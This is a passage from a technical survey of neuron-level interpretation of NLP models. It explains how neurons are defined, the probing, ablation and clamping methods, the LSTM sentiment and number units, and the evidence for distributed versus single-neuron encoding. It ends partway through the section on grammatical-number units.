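# Neuron-level interpretation of neural NLP models

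## What a neuron is, and why study one instead of the whole vector

Neuron-level interpretation in natural language processing (NLP) takes a neural network that already translates or generates text and tries to work out what individual numbers inside it track, such as whether a noun is plural, a verb is in the past tense, or a film review is favourable. This research grew from about 2015, first on recurrent networks and later on transformers, the architecture behind most current large language models. Researchers were partly curious about how such networks organise what they learn about language, but they also hoped for practical benefits. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) mentions two possible uses, making models smaller by removing unimportant neurons and reducing bias by finding the neurons responsible for attributes such as gender or race.

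### Vectors, coordinates and neurons

A neural language model turns each piece of text (a word, part of a word or a single character) into a list of numbers. It then computes a series of further lists from that one, and the last list gives, for example, the probability of each possible next word. Each intermediate list is an activation vector. A vector with 768 entries is a point in a space with 768 axes, and each entry, or coordinate, is the point's position along one axis.

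A neuron, in the broad sense usual in NLP, is one such coordinate. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, define it as the output of a single dimension from any component of the network. Its activation is the number it takes for a given input. When a model processes a thousand words, each neuron produces a thousand activations, which a researcher can compare with some property of those words, such as whether each one is plural.

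The early studies used recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time and carry a state forward. The most popular kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), carries two vectors. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give the update as

$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g, \qquad h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the cell state, which serves as memory, and $h_t$ is the hidden state, which is passed to the next layer and used for prediction. The sign $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The vector $g$ holds candidate new content, with values between −1 and 1, and the three gates $f$, $i$ and $o$ hold values between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f$ sets the fraction of the old memory that is kept, the input gate $i$ sets the fraction of the new content that is added, and the output gate $o$ sets how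 much of the memory shows in the hidden state. A coordinate with $f$ near 1 and $i$ near 0 can therefore hold a value across many words, which makes the cell state a natural place to look for information such as the grammatical number of a subject whose verb has not yet appeared.

The names for these coordinates vary. Karpathy and colleagues called them "cells" and displayed the tanh of the cell state. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, called them "units" and also used the tanh of the cell state, from a network with 4,096 units. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, also called them units and numbered them from 1 to 1,300, across two layers of 650.

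Transformers have no such memory. Each token (a word or word fragment) has a vector that passes up a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Within a layer, an attention block, divided into several heads, brings in information from other tokens. A feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. The paper that introduced the architecture, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), gives the feed-forward block as

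$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The first matrix expands the vector from 512 coordinates to 2,048. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, known as ReLU, replaces every negative coordinate with zero, and the second matrix brings the result back to 512.

The number of neurons in a model depends on what counts as a neuron. BERT-base, the smaller version of *BERT* (2018), is the transformer on which much of the neuron literature is based. It has 12 layers. The vector that leaves each layer (the layer output) has 768 coordinates, each of the layer's 12 attention heads outputs 64, and the inner vector of the feed-forward block has 3,072. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 9,984 neurons, which is 768 for each of the 12 layer outputs and another 768 for the embeddings that enter the first layer. They counted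 a coordinate as a neuron even when a whole transformer block produced it. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used the word for the hidden units inside the feed-forward blocks. There are 36,864 of those, and none is among the 9,984. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, keep the word for values that come straight out of a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate, and call everything else a "unit" or "dimension".

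"A neuron in BERT encodes tense" is thus an incomplete statement until someone names the component.

### Probes, ablation and clamping

The most common tool in this work is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe the standard method. Researchers train the network on its own task, freeze its weights, run it over text that carries linguistic labels, and record the activations. They then train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations. Its accuracy on new text measures how well the activations predict the property. Other papers call this a diagnostic classifier or an auxiliary prediction task. Most probes in neuron studies are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. Durrani and colleagues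 preferred linear probes because the weights can also serve as a measure of each neuron's importance.

A probe shows that the property can be predicted from the vector, but not that the network relies on that information. Belinkov and Glass cite a case in which a classifier recovered tense from a translation system's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, while the system's translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time.

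To find out what the network relies on, researchers ablate a neuron, which means setting its activation to zero or some other uninformative value, and measure what changes. Lakretz and colleagues did this to every unit of their network, one at a time. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues zeroed chosen coordinates of all the output vectors of the encoder (the half of a translation system that processes the source sentence) and let the other half translate from what remained. Dalvi and colleagues also zeroed neurons in the input to the *probe*. This is called ablation too, but it tests how far the probe, rather than the network, depends on the neuron.

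Clamping holds a neuron at a chosen value while the model runs, to steer the output. Radford and colleagues fixed one unit at −1 or 1 at every step while their network wrote product reviews, and the reviews were mostly negative or mostly positive, respectively. The term is also used loosely, and some authors write "clamp to zero" where others write "ablate".

### Is it in the vector, and how is it arranged there?

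Most early probing fed the entire vector to the classifier. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, called this extrinsic probing, which shows only that a property is predictable from the representation. Intrinsic probing also examines how the representation encodes the property. They framed it as a search for the set of at most $k$ neurons from which a probe best predicts the property on held-out words. A property is focused if a handful of neurons does nearly as well as the full vector, and distributed if the probe needs hundreds.

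Their opening illustration plots two of BERT's 768 layer-output neurons, which together largely separate English past tense from present. A probe on the whole vector could classify tense perfectly without revealing this. Searching for such neurons takes a lot of computation, because 768 neurons form 294,528 pairs, before counting larger groups. Much of the field's work has therefore gone into shortcuts, which Sajjad and colleagues sort into five families.

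The debate over focused and distributed codes comes from neuroscience. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Jerome Lettvin coined the phrase around 1969, partly as a joke, and it became shorthand for the view that single cells represent single things. The rival view is that a pattern across many cells represents each thing. The evidence is mixed. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, cite recordings of cells in the human medial temporal lobe that fire for one particular person across different formats, and of cells in the frontal lobes of macaques that respond to several task variables at once. NLP researchers deliberately borrowed the terms. Lakretz and colleagues called two of their units "grandmother" cells, and Bau and colleagues offered their results as a contribution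 to the same debate.

One weakness of the analogy is that a coordinate exists only relative to a set of axes, whereas a brain cell is a physical object whose boundaries experimenters don't choose.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation vector separates singular nouns from plural ones, and the two are equally common. The average plural vector is $u$, a vector of length 1, and the average singular vector is $-u$. Each coordinate has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.5.

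The best probe on the whole vector measures how far a point lies along $u$ and checks the sign. That measurement averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other. Its standard deviation is 0.5 for any direction of $u$ because the noise is the same in all directions. The probe is wrong only when noise pushes a point more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is $\Phi(1/0.5) = \Phi(2) \approx 97.7\%$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

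A probe restricted to one neuron scores 97.7% if $u$ runs along that neuron's axis, because the axis then carries the entire difference. If $u$ is spread evenly across $k$ coordinates, each gets only $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the difference (the squares have to sum to 1) while its noise stays at 0.5, so the best single neuron scores $\Phi(2/\sqrt{k})$.

| Coordinates over which $u$ lies evenly | Whole-vector probe | Best single neuron | Whole-vector probe after zeroing that neuron |
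|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 50% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 57.9% | 97.7% |
| 768 | 97.7% | 52.9% | 97.7% |

In the third row it takes 50 of the hundred neurons together to reach the 92.1% that one neuron manages in the second.

All four rows can describe the same cloud of points, with the same distances between them, on different axes. A rotation turns the first row into the last. An ordinary linear probe on the whole vector performs equally well on either, because its weights can rotate with the data. An exception is a probe whose training penalises the sum of the absolute weights to favour a few neurons. The claim that "one neuron carries number" therefore depends on the axes as well as the property, and it is interesting only if there is some reason to think the axes are not arbitrary.

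### When the axes are special

The coordinates of some vectors look arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) argues this for word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input. If every embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix $M$, and the weights that come next are multiplied by $M^{-1}$, the network's output stays the same even though the coordinates have changed. Nothing in training favors one version over the other, so we shouldn't expect any given coordinate to mean anything in particular.

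Rotating a vector and later rotating it back can change the result if a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately in between. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves alone, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates a classical lemma that, for the usual nonlinearities, the only invertible linear maps that can be applied before the nonlinearity and undone after it without changing the result are those that reorder the coordinates and perhaps rescale each one. With ReLU the rescaling must be positive, and with GELU, the smoother function in BERT's feed-forward blocks, no rescaling is possible. The lemma doesn't cover the gated feed-forward blocks in LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, but reordering and rescaling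 are their symmetries too. So the order of feed-forward neurons is arbitrary, and sometimes their scale is too, but the axes are not. The same reasoning applies to the LSTM, whose gates and tanh all act on each coordinate separately.

This is why Elhage et al. and Ferrando et al. use "neuron" only for coordinates of this kind. They call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

Special axes make properties more likely to line up with neurons but don't guarantee it. A network may represent more properties than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) addresses when the axes matter. It proves, under stated conditions, that if a task is hard enough to make a layer use all its nonlinear axes, then two networks whose adjacent layers match up to a linear map must also match axis by axis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025)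 tested whether activations cluster around particular directions after training, and traced the special status of the ordinary axes to the activation function being applied to each coordinate separately.

The transformer's layer output, where Durrani and colleagues found their 9,984 neurons, is the awkward case because no nonlinearity of this kind acts on it. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step between blocks, has a learned multiplier for each coordinate, but Ferrando and colleagues point out that one can fold those multipliers into the next matrix. Elhage and colleagues therefore list the layer output among the vectors without a privileged basis, which would make its neurons no better than random directions.

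De Varda and colleagues tested this in 12 language models. For each unit of a target (another model, a small region of a human brain scan, or a linguistic property), they found the single layer-output neuron that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation again on held-out text. They repeated the matching after rotating the model's vectors at random. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation, and it fell in all 12 pairs. For linguistic properties, the average drop ranged from 0.018, on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, to 0.054, on ratings of how strongly words evoke the senses. The original axes were also far from the best available, since a rotation chosen to maximise the match beat them for every model on every target. They call the axes "partially canonical".

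Most of this small preference appears during training. The gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 in networks with random weights, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and reached 0.014 by the end of training. De Varda and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the choice of axes even where the architecture does not. Their figures also provide a baseline for claims about layer-output neurons, since a correlation of 0.27 is much less impressive when a random direction reaches 0.25.

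## Single cells found by inspection, and the sentiment neuron, 2015 to 2017

Karpathy and colleagues looked for interpretable cells in LSTMs that they had trained to predict text one character at a time. They used *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of English with little markup, and 6.2 million characters of source code from the Linux kernel, where brackets, indentation and comments follow strict rules. The networks were given no labels for this structure, so any cell that learned to track it did so because this helped predict the next character.

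### Colouring text by the value of one cell

To inspect a cell by eye, they ran a trained network over a passage, took the tanh of the cell's state at every character, and printed the passage with each character coloured by that value, from red at −1 to blue at +1. If the colour changes where a quotation opens and changes back where it closes, the cell is a candidate quotation cell.

Karpathy and colleagues found several interpretable cells. One started each line at a high value, which fell a little with every character until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the brackets that follow an "if" in code, and one grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though error signals travelled back through at most 100 characters during training, so training could never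 directly reward the network for remembering anything longer. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such cells first develop on short quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from statistics about the 20 before it. The LSTM was much better at predicting line breaks in *War and Peace*, which come about every 70 characters, beyond the 20-gram model's range. In the Linux code, it was only slightly better at predicting a closing brace when the opening brace was within 20 characters, but clearly better when the opening brace was further back. So the network as a whole must have kept some record of line length and open braces, and one cell looked just like a line counter. The network plausibly used that cell to predict line breaks, but Karpathy and colleagues did not test this by switching the cell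 off to see whether those predictions got worse.

Their paper doesn't include a count of the cells that could not be interpreted. In a May 2015 blog post, Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had learned something interesting and interpretable, while a large portion did nothing interpretable. The post also showed neurons from a network trained on Wikipedia's source text. One was active inside web addresses, another was active inside the double square brackets that mark links, and a third changed roughly linearly between the opening and closing brackets. Karpathy called these conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is large and mostly distributed.

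The post gives no criterion for the 5%, and the figure could be too low or too high. Coloured text makes it easy to spot properties that begin and end at a visible mark, such as a quotation, but a cell that tracked whether the subject of the sentence is plural might look like noise to someone who wasn't checking for it. An observer who scans many cells without fixed hypotheses will also probably find a few that match some pattern in one passage by chance.

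### Counters, function words and top contexts

Networks that read whole words have neurons that count too. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, trained small LSTMs, with 64 neurons in each component, on text in many languages. They correlated every neuron with the number of words read so far. Some neurons in the memory cell followed it closely, but none in the hidden layer or the gates did. In the same year, Shi, Knight and Yuret reported in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* that a group of hidden units in translation systems tracks how long the output should be. Researchers found position neurons again when they began to rank all the neurons in translation systems.

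Qian and colleagues found a hidden-layer neuron in their English model that responded strongly to function words such as "a". It still responded to "a" when they shuffled the words of a sentence, which suggests that it tracked the word itself and not its grammatical role. Another neuron seemed to depend on context. It responded to prepositions that introduce a phrase, as in "lives in the central area", but not to those that belong to the preceding verb, as in "check it in". Many neurons showed no pattern that they could interpret. When they trained probes on all 64 neurons of a component to predict grammatical properties of the current word, the input and forget gates generally did best, and the memory cell, which had the clearest counters, generally did worst.

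Inspecting coloured passages one cell at a time is slow. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2016) proposed a faster method called "top K contexts". The method runs the network over a corpus and records the activation of every unit at every word. For each unit, it then lists the $K$ words at which the unit was most active, each with the words just before it. A person reads the list and looks for what its entries have in common.

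Kádár and colleagues applied this method to a network with two pathways that read the same image captions. One pathway learned to predict the features of the picture, the other to predict the next word. For one unit in the picture pathway, all of the top 20 contexts concerned home electronics ("cords and cables"). A unit in the word pathway responded to a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving". In the paper's published version (2017), they conclude that the language models react more strongly than the picture pathway to contexts that represent syntactic constructions.

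Kádár and colleagues state openly that their method assumes high activation indicates importance. Looking at only twenty contexts from a whole corpus also leaves nearly all of a unit's behaviour unexamined, and later work on units that respond to several unrelated things showed that even a consistent set of top contexts can be misleading. In a second analysis, which partly guards against reading too much into individual words, they trained a classifier to predict each word's grammatical function from the unit activations, the word itself and the words just before it. A unit could get a large weight only if it added information that those words did not already provide. Even so, some of the units with the largest weights seemed to provide only cues about particular words.

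### One unit out of 4,096

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a general representation of text from which a simple classifier could learn sentiment with few labelled examples. They were not looking for individual neurons. They suspected that earlier attempts had given disappointing results partly because researchers trained the networks on novels and then tested them on product reviews.

The training data were 82 million Amazon product reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes (in English text, a byte is roughly a character). The network was a single-layer multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units, a variant of the LSTM in which the recurrent step depends more flexibly on the incoming byte. It went through the reviews once, predicting each next byte, which took about a month on four graphics processors. The training objective used no sentiment labels.

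To classify a review, they ran the network to the end of the text, took the tanh of the final cell state, and gave those 4,096 numbers to a logistic regression classifier. They trained the classifier with an L1 penalty because this worked better than the more usual L2 penalty when labels were scarce. The classifier minimises

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

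where $x_i$ is the vector for review $i$, $y_i$ is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, $w$ holds one weight per unit, $b$ is a constant and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An L2 penalty would add up $w_j^2$ instead of $|w_j|$.

Unlike the L2 penalty, the L1 penalty depends on how the classifier's weight vector lines up with the units' axes. Suppose the best weight vector has length $a$. The L2 penalty is proportional to $a^2$ whatever the vector's direction. The sum in the L1 penalty is $a$ if the vector lies along one unit's axis, but $a\sqrt{k}$ if it is spread evenly across $k$ units, which comes to $64a$ for all 4,096 units. An L1 penalty therefore helps when the useful direction lies close to a few axes and most units are irrelevant. Its success led Radford and colleagues to compare the contributions of individual units on several datasets, and they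 found one that stood out.

Radford and colleagues tested the unit on IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews. The distribution of its final values had two separate peaks, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier on all 4,096 units. It also beat a strong supervised system based on word sequences (91.87%), though not the best system of the time (94.09%). They inferred that the unit holds nearly all the information the network retains about sentiment.

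On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews, their classifier reached 91.8% accuracy. It needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to pass the previous record of 90.2%, set by a combination of 30 models. The classifier used all 4,096 units, and the sentiment unit alone is less accurate on these sentences.

Radford and colleagues also tried a set of 598,000 Yelp reviews, which mostly concern local businesses. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, then rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of examples grew ten-thousandfold. The final figure, 95.22%, was slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier on frequent word sequences. This plateau would be expected if the classifier relied mainly on one unit, because a few examples are enough to set a threshold. Radford and colleagues offered other explanations.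 A network trained on product reviews may not capture matters such as hospitality and location, a byte-level network may mostly represent the last few sentences of a long review, and a linear classifier on fixed activations will eventually saturate.

Radford and colleagues also clamped the sentiment neuron at +1 or −1 while the model generated reviews. The samples generated at +1 included "Best hammock ever!", and those at −1 included complaints about blank packages and broken products. The negative samples sometimes contained favourable sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They printed a short list of random samples and did not measure how often clamping worked.

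"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" (2017) calls it an open question why the network represents sentiment in a single unit. Knowing whether a review is favourable should help a great deal in predicting its next words, so it makes sense for the network to track sentiment somewhere. The paper suggests that the LSTM's gates, which multiply coordinate by coordinate, may encourage the network to do this in one unit. It describes the sentiment unit as a scaled-up version of Karpathy's quotation cell.

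### What the other 4,095 units hold

The difference between 92.30% for the sentiment unit alone and 92.88% with the other units included measures how much the other units add. It doesn't show that nearly all the information about sentiment is in that one unit. The other units might add little because they contain little information about sentiment, or because they duplicate what the sentiment unit already carries.

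Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, distinguished the two cases by removing the unit from the classifier's input and retraining the classifier. They used Radford and colleagues' released weights but split each dataset into training and test sets themselves, so their figures differ slightly from the originals. MR is another set of short film reviews, and CR is a set of customer reviews.

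| Classifier input | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment unit lowered the classifier's score by at most 0.66 points, and on SST the score rose slightly. The remaining units did better than the sentiment unit alone on all four datasets. The sentiment unit came closest to the full vector on IMDB, the dataset on which Radford and colleagues had based their inference. It scored 0.8 points below the full vector there and at least three points below it on the other datasets.

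These figures don't fit the worked example in the previous section, where each coordinate had independent noise. In that model, accuracy is $\Phi(z)$, and $z^2$ for the whole vector is the sum of $z^2$ for separate groups of neurons. For the IMDB column, $z$ is 1.424 for all units and 1.370 for the sentiment unit. The other 4,095 units should then have $z = \sqrt{1.424^2-1.370^2}\approx 0.39$ and an accuracy of only about 65%, but they reach 91.77%. The natural explanation is that they largely repeat the sentiment unit's information, probably including many of its mistakes.

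The duplicate information is also spread across many units. Donnelly and Roegiest trained SST classifiers on 1,000 random sets of 100 units each. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution, even though a random set includes that unit only about 2.4% of the time. They also removed units one after another, starting with those the full classifier weighted most heavily. Accuracy fell to the level of the sentiment unit only when about 100 units remained, and then dropped steeply.

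This refutes the claim that the unit holds most of the network's information about sentiment. The unit is still unusual because it does nearly as well alone as a hundred random units, although Donnelly and Roegiest found other single units that came close. It was also not an accident of one training run. When they trained their own copy of the network, they again found a strongly predictive unit, this time with the opposite sign, as NVIDIA had in an earlier reproduction. The sign is arbitrary, because $\tanh(-x)=-\tanh(x)$ and the weights around a unit can change sign to compensate. Finding such a unit in separate training runs supports the idea that something in the architecture favours the coordinate axes.

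Their deletion test removed the unit only from the classifier's input, after the network had already processed the review. While the network was running, the unit's value fed into the other units at every step through the recurrent weights, so some of the sentiment information in those units may have come from it. Testing whether the network can track sentiment without the unit would require holding it at zero throughout the review and then reading the other units, an experiment neither paper reports.

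The final state seems to reflect the sentiment of the most recent text more than that of the whole review. Donnelly and Roegiest appended one word, "Wonderful", to each SST test sentence, and the accuracy of the classifier using all the final-state features fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Appending "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one word barely mattered, but ten words reduced accuracy to 50.30% for "Wonderful" and 53.17% for "Terrible". The accuracy of a classifier using activations averaged over the whole text hardly changed in most of these tests. However, this classifier gave large weights to more units, and without added words it was less accurate than the final-state classifier on the three sets of short texts. These results agree with Radford and colleagues' description of their unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, although the appended-word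 test used the whole vector, not the unit alone.

### What clamping shows

Clamping a unit intervenes in the network. If fixing one unit at −1 makes the generated reviews negative, later computation depends on that unit. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the network also takes its own generated text as input.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network's tendency to write favourable words is a weighted sum of the sentiment unit, with weight 1, and a hundred other units, with weight 0.05 each. When every unit is at 1, the others contribute 5 and the sentiment unit contributes 1, a sixth of the total. If an experimenter clamps the sentiment unit at −1 and lets the network write from an empty page, the other units start near zero, so the clamped unit tips the first few words towards complaint. The network reads those words back in, the other units turn negative in response,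 and from then on they contribute most of the sum. Clamping the unit therefore produces a thoroughly unfavourable review, even though the unit normally makes only a minor contribution. Nothing in the published samples rules out such a case.

Clamping also holds the unit at an extreme value for every byte, whatever the words are, whereas in ordinary text its value rises and falls as the review goes on.

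Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, measured the effect of fixing the sentiment unit at +1 or −1. They gave a 4,096-unit multiplicative LSTM a real review as a starting text, had it write 20 more, and used a separate classifier, about 96% accurate on real reviews, to check whether each new review had the same sentiment as the original. They did this for 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 Yelp reviews. With the unit fixed, the share of new reviews that matched rose from 63.2% to 70.7% on Amazon but fell slightly on Yelp, from 71.0% to 70.1%.

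The match rate expected by chance is 50%, so about 70% is modest for a unit that supposedly controls sentiment, and on Yelp clamping made no measurable difference. The test was harder than the original demonstration in one respect, because the starting review had set the other units before the network began generating text. It therefore better measures how much the unit matters when the rest of the network also holds information from a review.

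### From a unit to a direction

The sentiment unit can be seen as a sentiment direction that happens to lie close to a single unit's axis. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in transformers, using GPT-2 small and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

They built short film reviews from a template, with either positive or negative adjectives and verbs, and recorded the layer outputs at the adjective. They computed a direction in five ways. The simplest subtracts the average vector for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. Another, k-means, divides the vectors into two clusters without using labels and takes the line between the two centres. The most elaborate, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction to have the largest possible effect on the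 model's output. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions were close to one another, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means the same direction), while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.024 to any of them.

None of the directions was sparse, so no small group of layer-output neurons carried sentiment. Tigges and colleagues expected this because the layer output has no privileged basis. A search for a sentiment neuron in the layer output would have missed sentiment, which is easy to find when the search covers all directions.

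To test whether the models use the direction, they took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of the vector that lies along it:

$$a' = a + \big((a^{*}-a)\cdot\theta\big)\,\theta$$

Here $a$ is the vector from one text, $a^{*}$ is the vector at the same place in the other, and $\theta$ is a unit vector in the sentiment direction. The swap changes only the component of $a$ along $\theta$. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, swapping along the DAS direction reversed the predicted sentiment in all of the template reviews and in 53.5% of pairs from SST. The figures were 72.7% and 14.8% for the k-means direction, and 0% and 0.6% for a random direction. DAS has an advantage because its training optimises the effect being measured, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit. The k-means effect is smaller but harder to attribute to overfitting.

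They also removed the direction from the network while it ran, the kind of experiment that is missing for the sentiment unit. They used SST examples that contained a comma and that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

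Removing the direction only at the commas caused an 18-point drop, nearly half of the total effect, although commas have no sentiment of their own. The models seem to store a phrase's sentiment at the punctuation that follows it and use it later. Sentiment is therefore spread across positions in the text as well as coordinates, and an experimenter who looks only at emotional words will miss part of it.

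It is less certain how far this is *the* sentiment direction. Tigges and colleagues suspect that it might split into several more specific directions, and say they may have found only the main component shared by the directions that different sentiment tasks use. The 62% also means that the model kept some ability to classify sentiment in other ways.

Individual neurons play a smaller role in this account. When a feed-forward neuron in a transformer is active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the layer output. Tigges and colleagues compared those vectors with the sentiment direction in GPT-2 small and found a distribution with very heavy tails, in which a few neurons align with the direction far better than the rest. The neurons they inspected respond to narrow patterns. One in layer 5 responds to negative words after contractions such as "didn't", one in layer 6 responds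 strongly to "but" after "not bad", and one in layer 3 responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". They traced the last of these back to several earlier components, including an attention head that attends from "hesitate" to the preceding word if that word is "not", and a neuron in layer 2 that responds to words such as "don't" and "no". They call these examples anecdotal, but suspect that such neurons are largely responsible for reversing a word's sentiment when it is negated.

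## Ablating one unit at a time: grammatical number and the doubts about selectivity, 2018 to 2019

Lakretz and colleagues studied grammatical number by switching off each unit of a network in turn while it read sentences. Nobody had reported doing this with the sentiment neuron. Number is easier to test than sentiment. An English present-tense verb has to match its subject ("the boy greets", "the boys greet"), so each sentence has one right answer, and an experimenter can put as many words as needed between the subject and the verb.

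Their network was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, which Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia text to predict the next word, with no specific training on agreement. Lakretz and colleagues fed it each sentence up to the verb and counted it as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

### Two units out of 1,300

They generated most of the sentences from templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural. In the easiest, the subject and verb are adjacent or separated by one or two adverbs. In the hardest, a second noun of the opposite number comes between them, as in "the boys near the car greet the guy", so a network that matched the verb to the most recent noun would always be wrong. They also used an existing test set of natural sentences.

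They then fixed one unit at a time at zero and ran the tests. Two units, both in the second layer, stood out. The paper gives a number only where accuracy fell by at least 10%, so a dash in this table means a smaller drop or none.

| Test | Intact network | Unit 776 zeroed | Unit 988 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| "the boys near the car kindly greet" | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
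| "the boys openly and deliberately greet" | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| "the boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| "the boy near the cars kindly greets" | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| "the boy openly and deliberately greets" | 98.7% | – | 82% |
| Natural sentences | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Ablating unit 776 lowered accuracy only for plural subjects, and ablating unit 988 lowered it only for singular ones, so Lakretz and colleagues called them the plural unit and the singular unit. Ablating no other unit consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to about chance. They found the same pattern in networks trained from other random starting points and with other settings.

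Ablating unit 988 had no comparable effect on the natural sentences, which mix easy and hard cases, so researchers who tested only on those sentences would have overlooked the unit.

### How a number unit stores the subject's number

For a single unit, the LSTM's update equations reduce to ordinary arithmetic:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

As before, $g_t$ is the candidate new content, and $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are the forget, input and output gates. Lakretz and colleagues first worked out what the singular unit would have to do to carry number through "the boy near the cars greets".

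At "boy", $g_t$ takes a value that marks the noun as singular. The forget gate drops towards 0, which erases the old content, and the input gate opens so that the new value enters the memory. During "near the cars", the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the memory hardly changes, even at "cars". Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the stored value affects the prediction.

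This works only if the gates are close to 0 or 1. A forget gate at 0.99 preserves 97% of the stored value over three words, but one at 0.8 preserves only 51%. With an input gate at 0.02, "cars" can add or subtract at most 0.02, because $g_t$ stays between −1 and 1.

The recorded gate values of both units closely matched this plan, except that the input gate did not close completely on the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the partly open gate helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

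The singular unit opens its input gate only for singular subjects, and the plural unit only for plural ones, which explains why each ablation hurt only one kind of sentence. Both units store their number as a negative value. Their weights to the output layer separate into one group for singular verbs and another for plural verbs, and the signs of these weights raise the probability of the matching form. Lakretz and colleagues found no such separation in two arbitrary units they checked for comparison. The number units also inhibit each other, so they are less likely to both be strongly active at once.

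### Unit 1150 and the timing of the gates

Something must set these gates according to whether a subject's verb is still to come, so Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure, measured as the number of phrases still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", this number rises to 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are".

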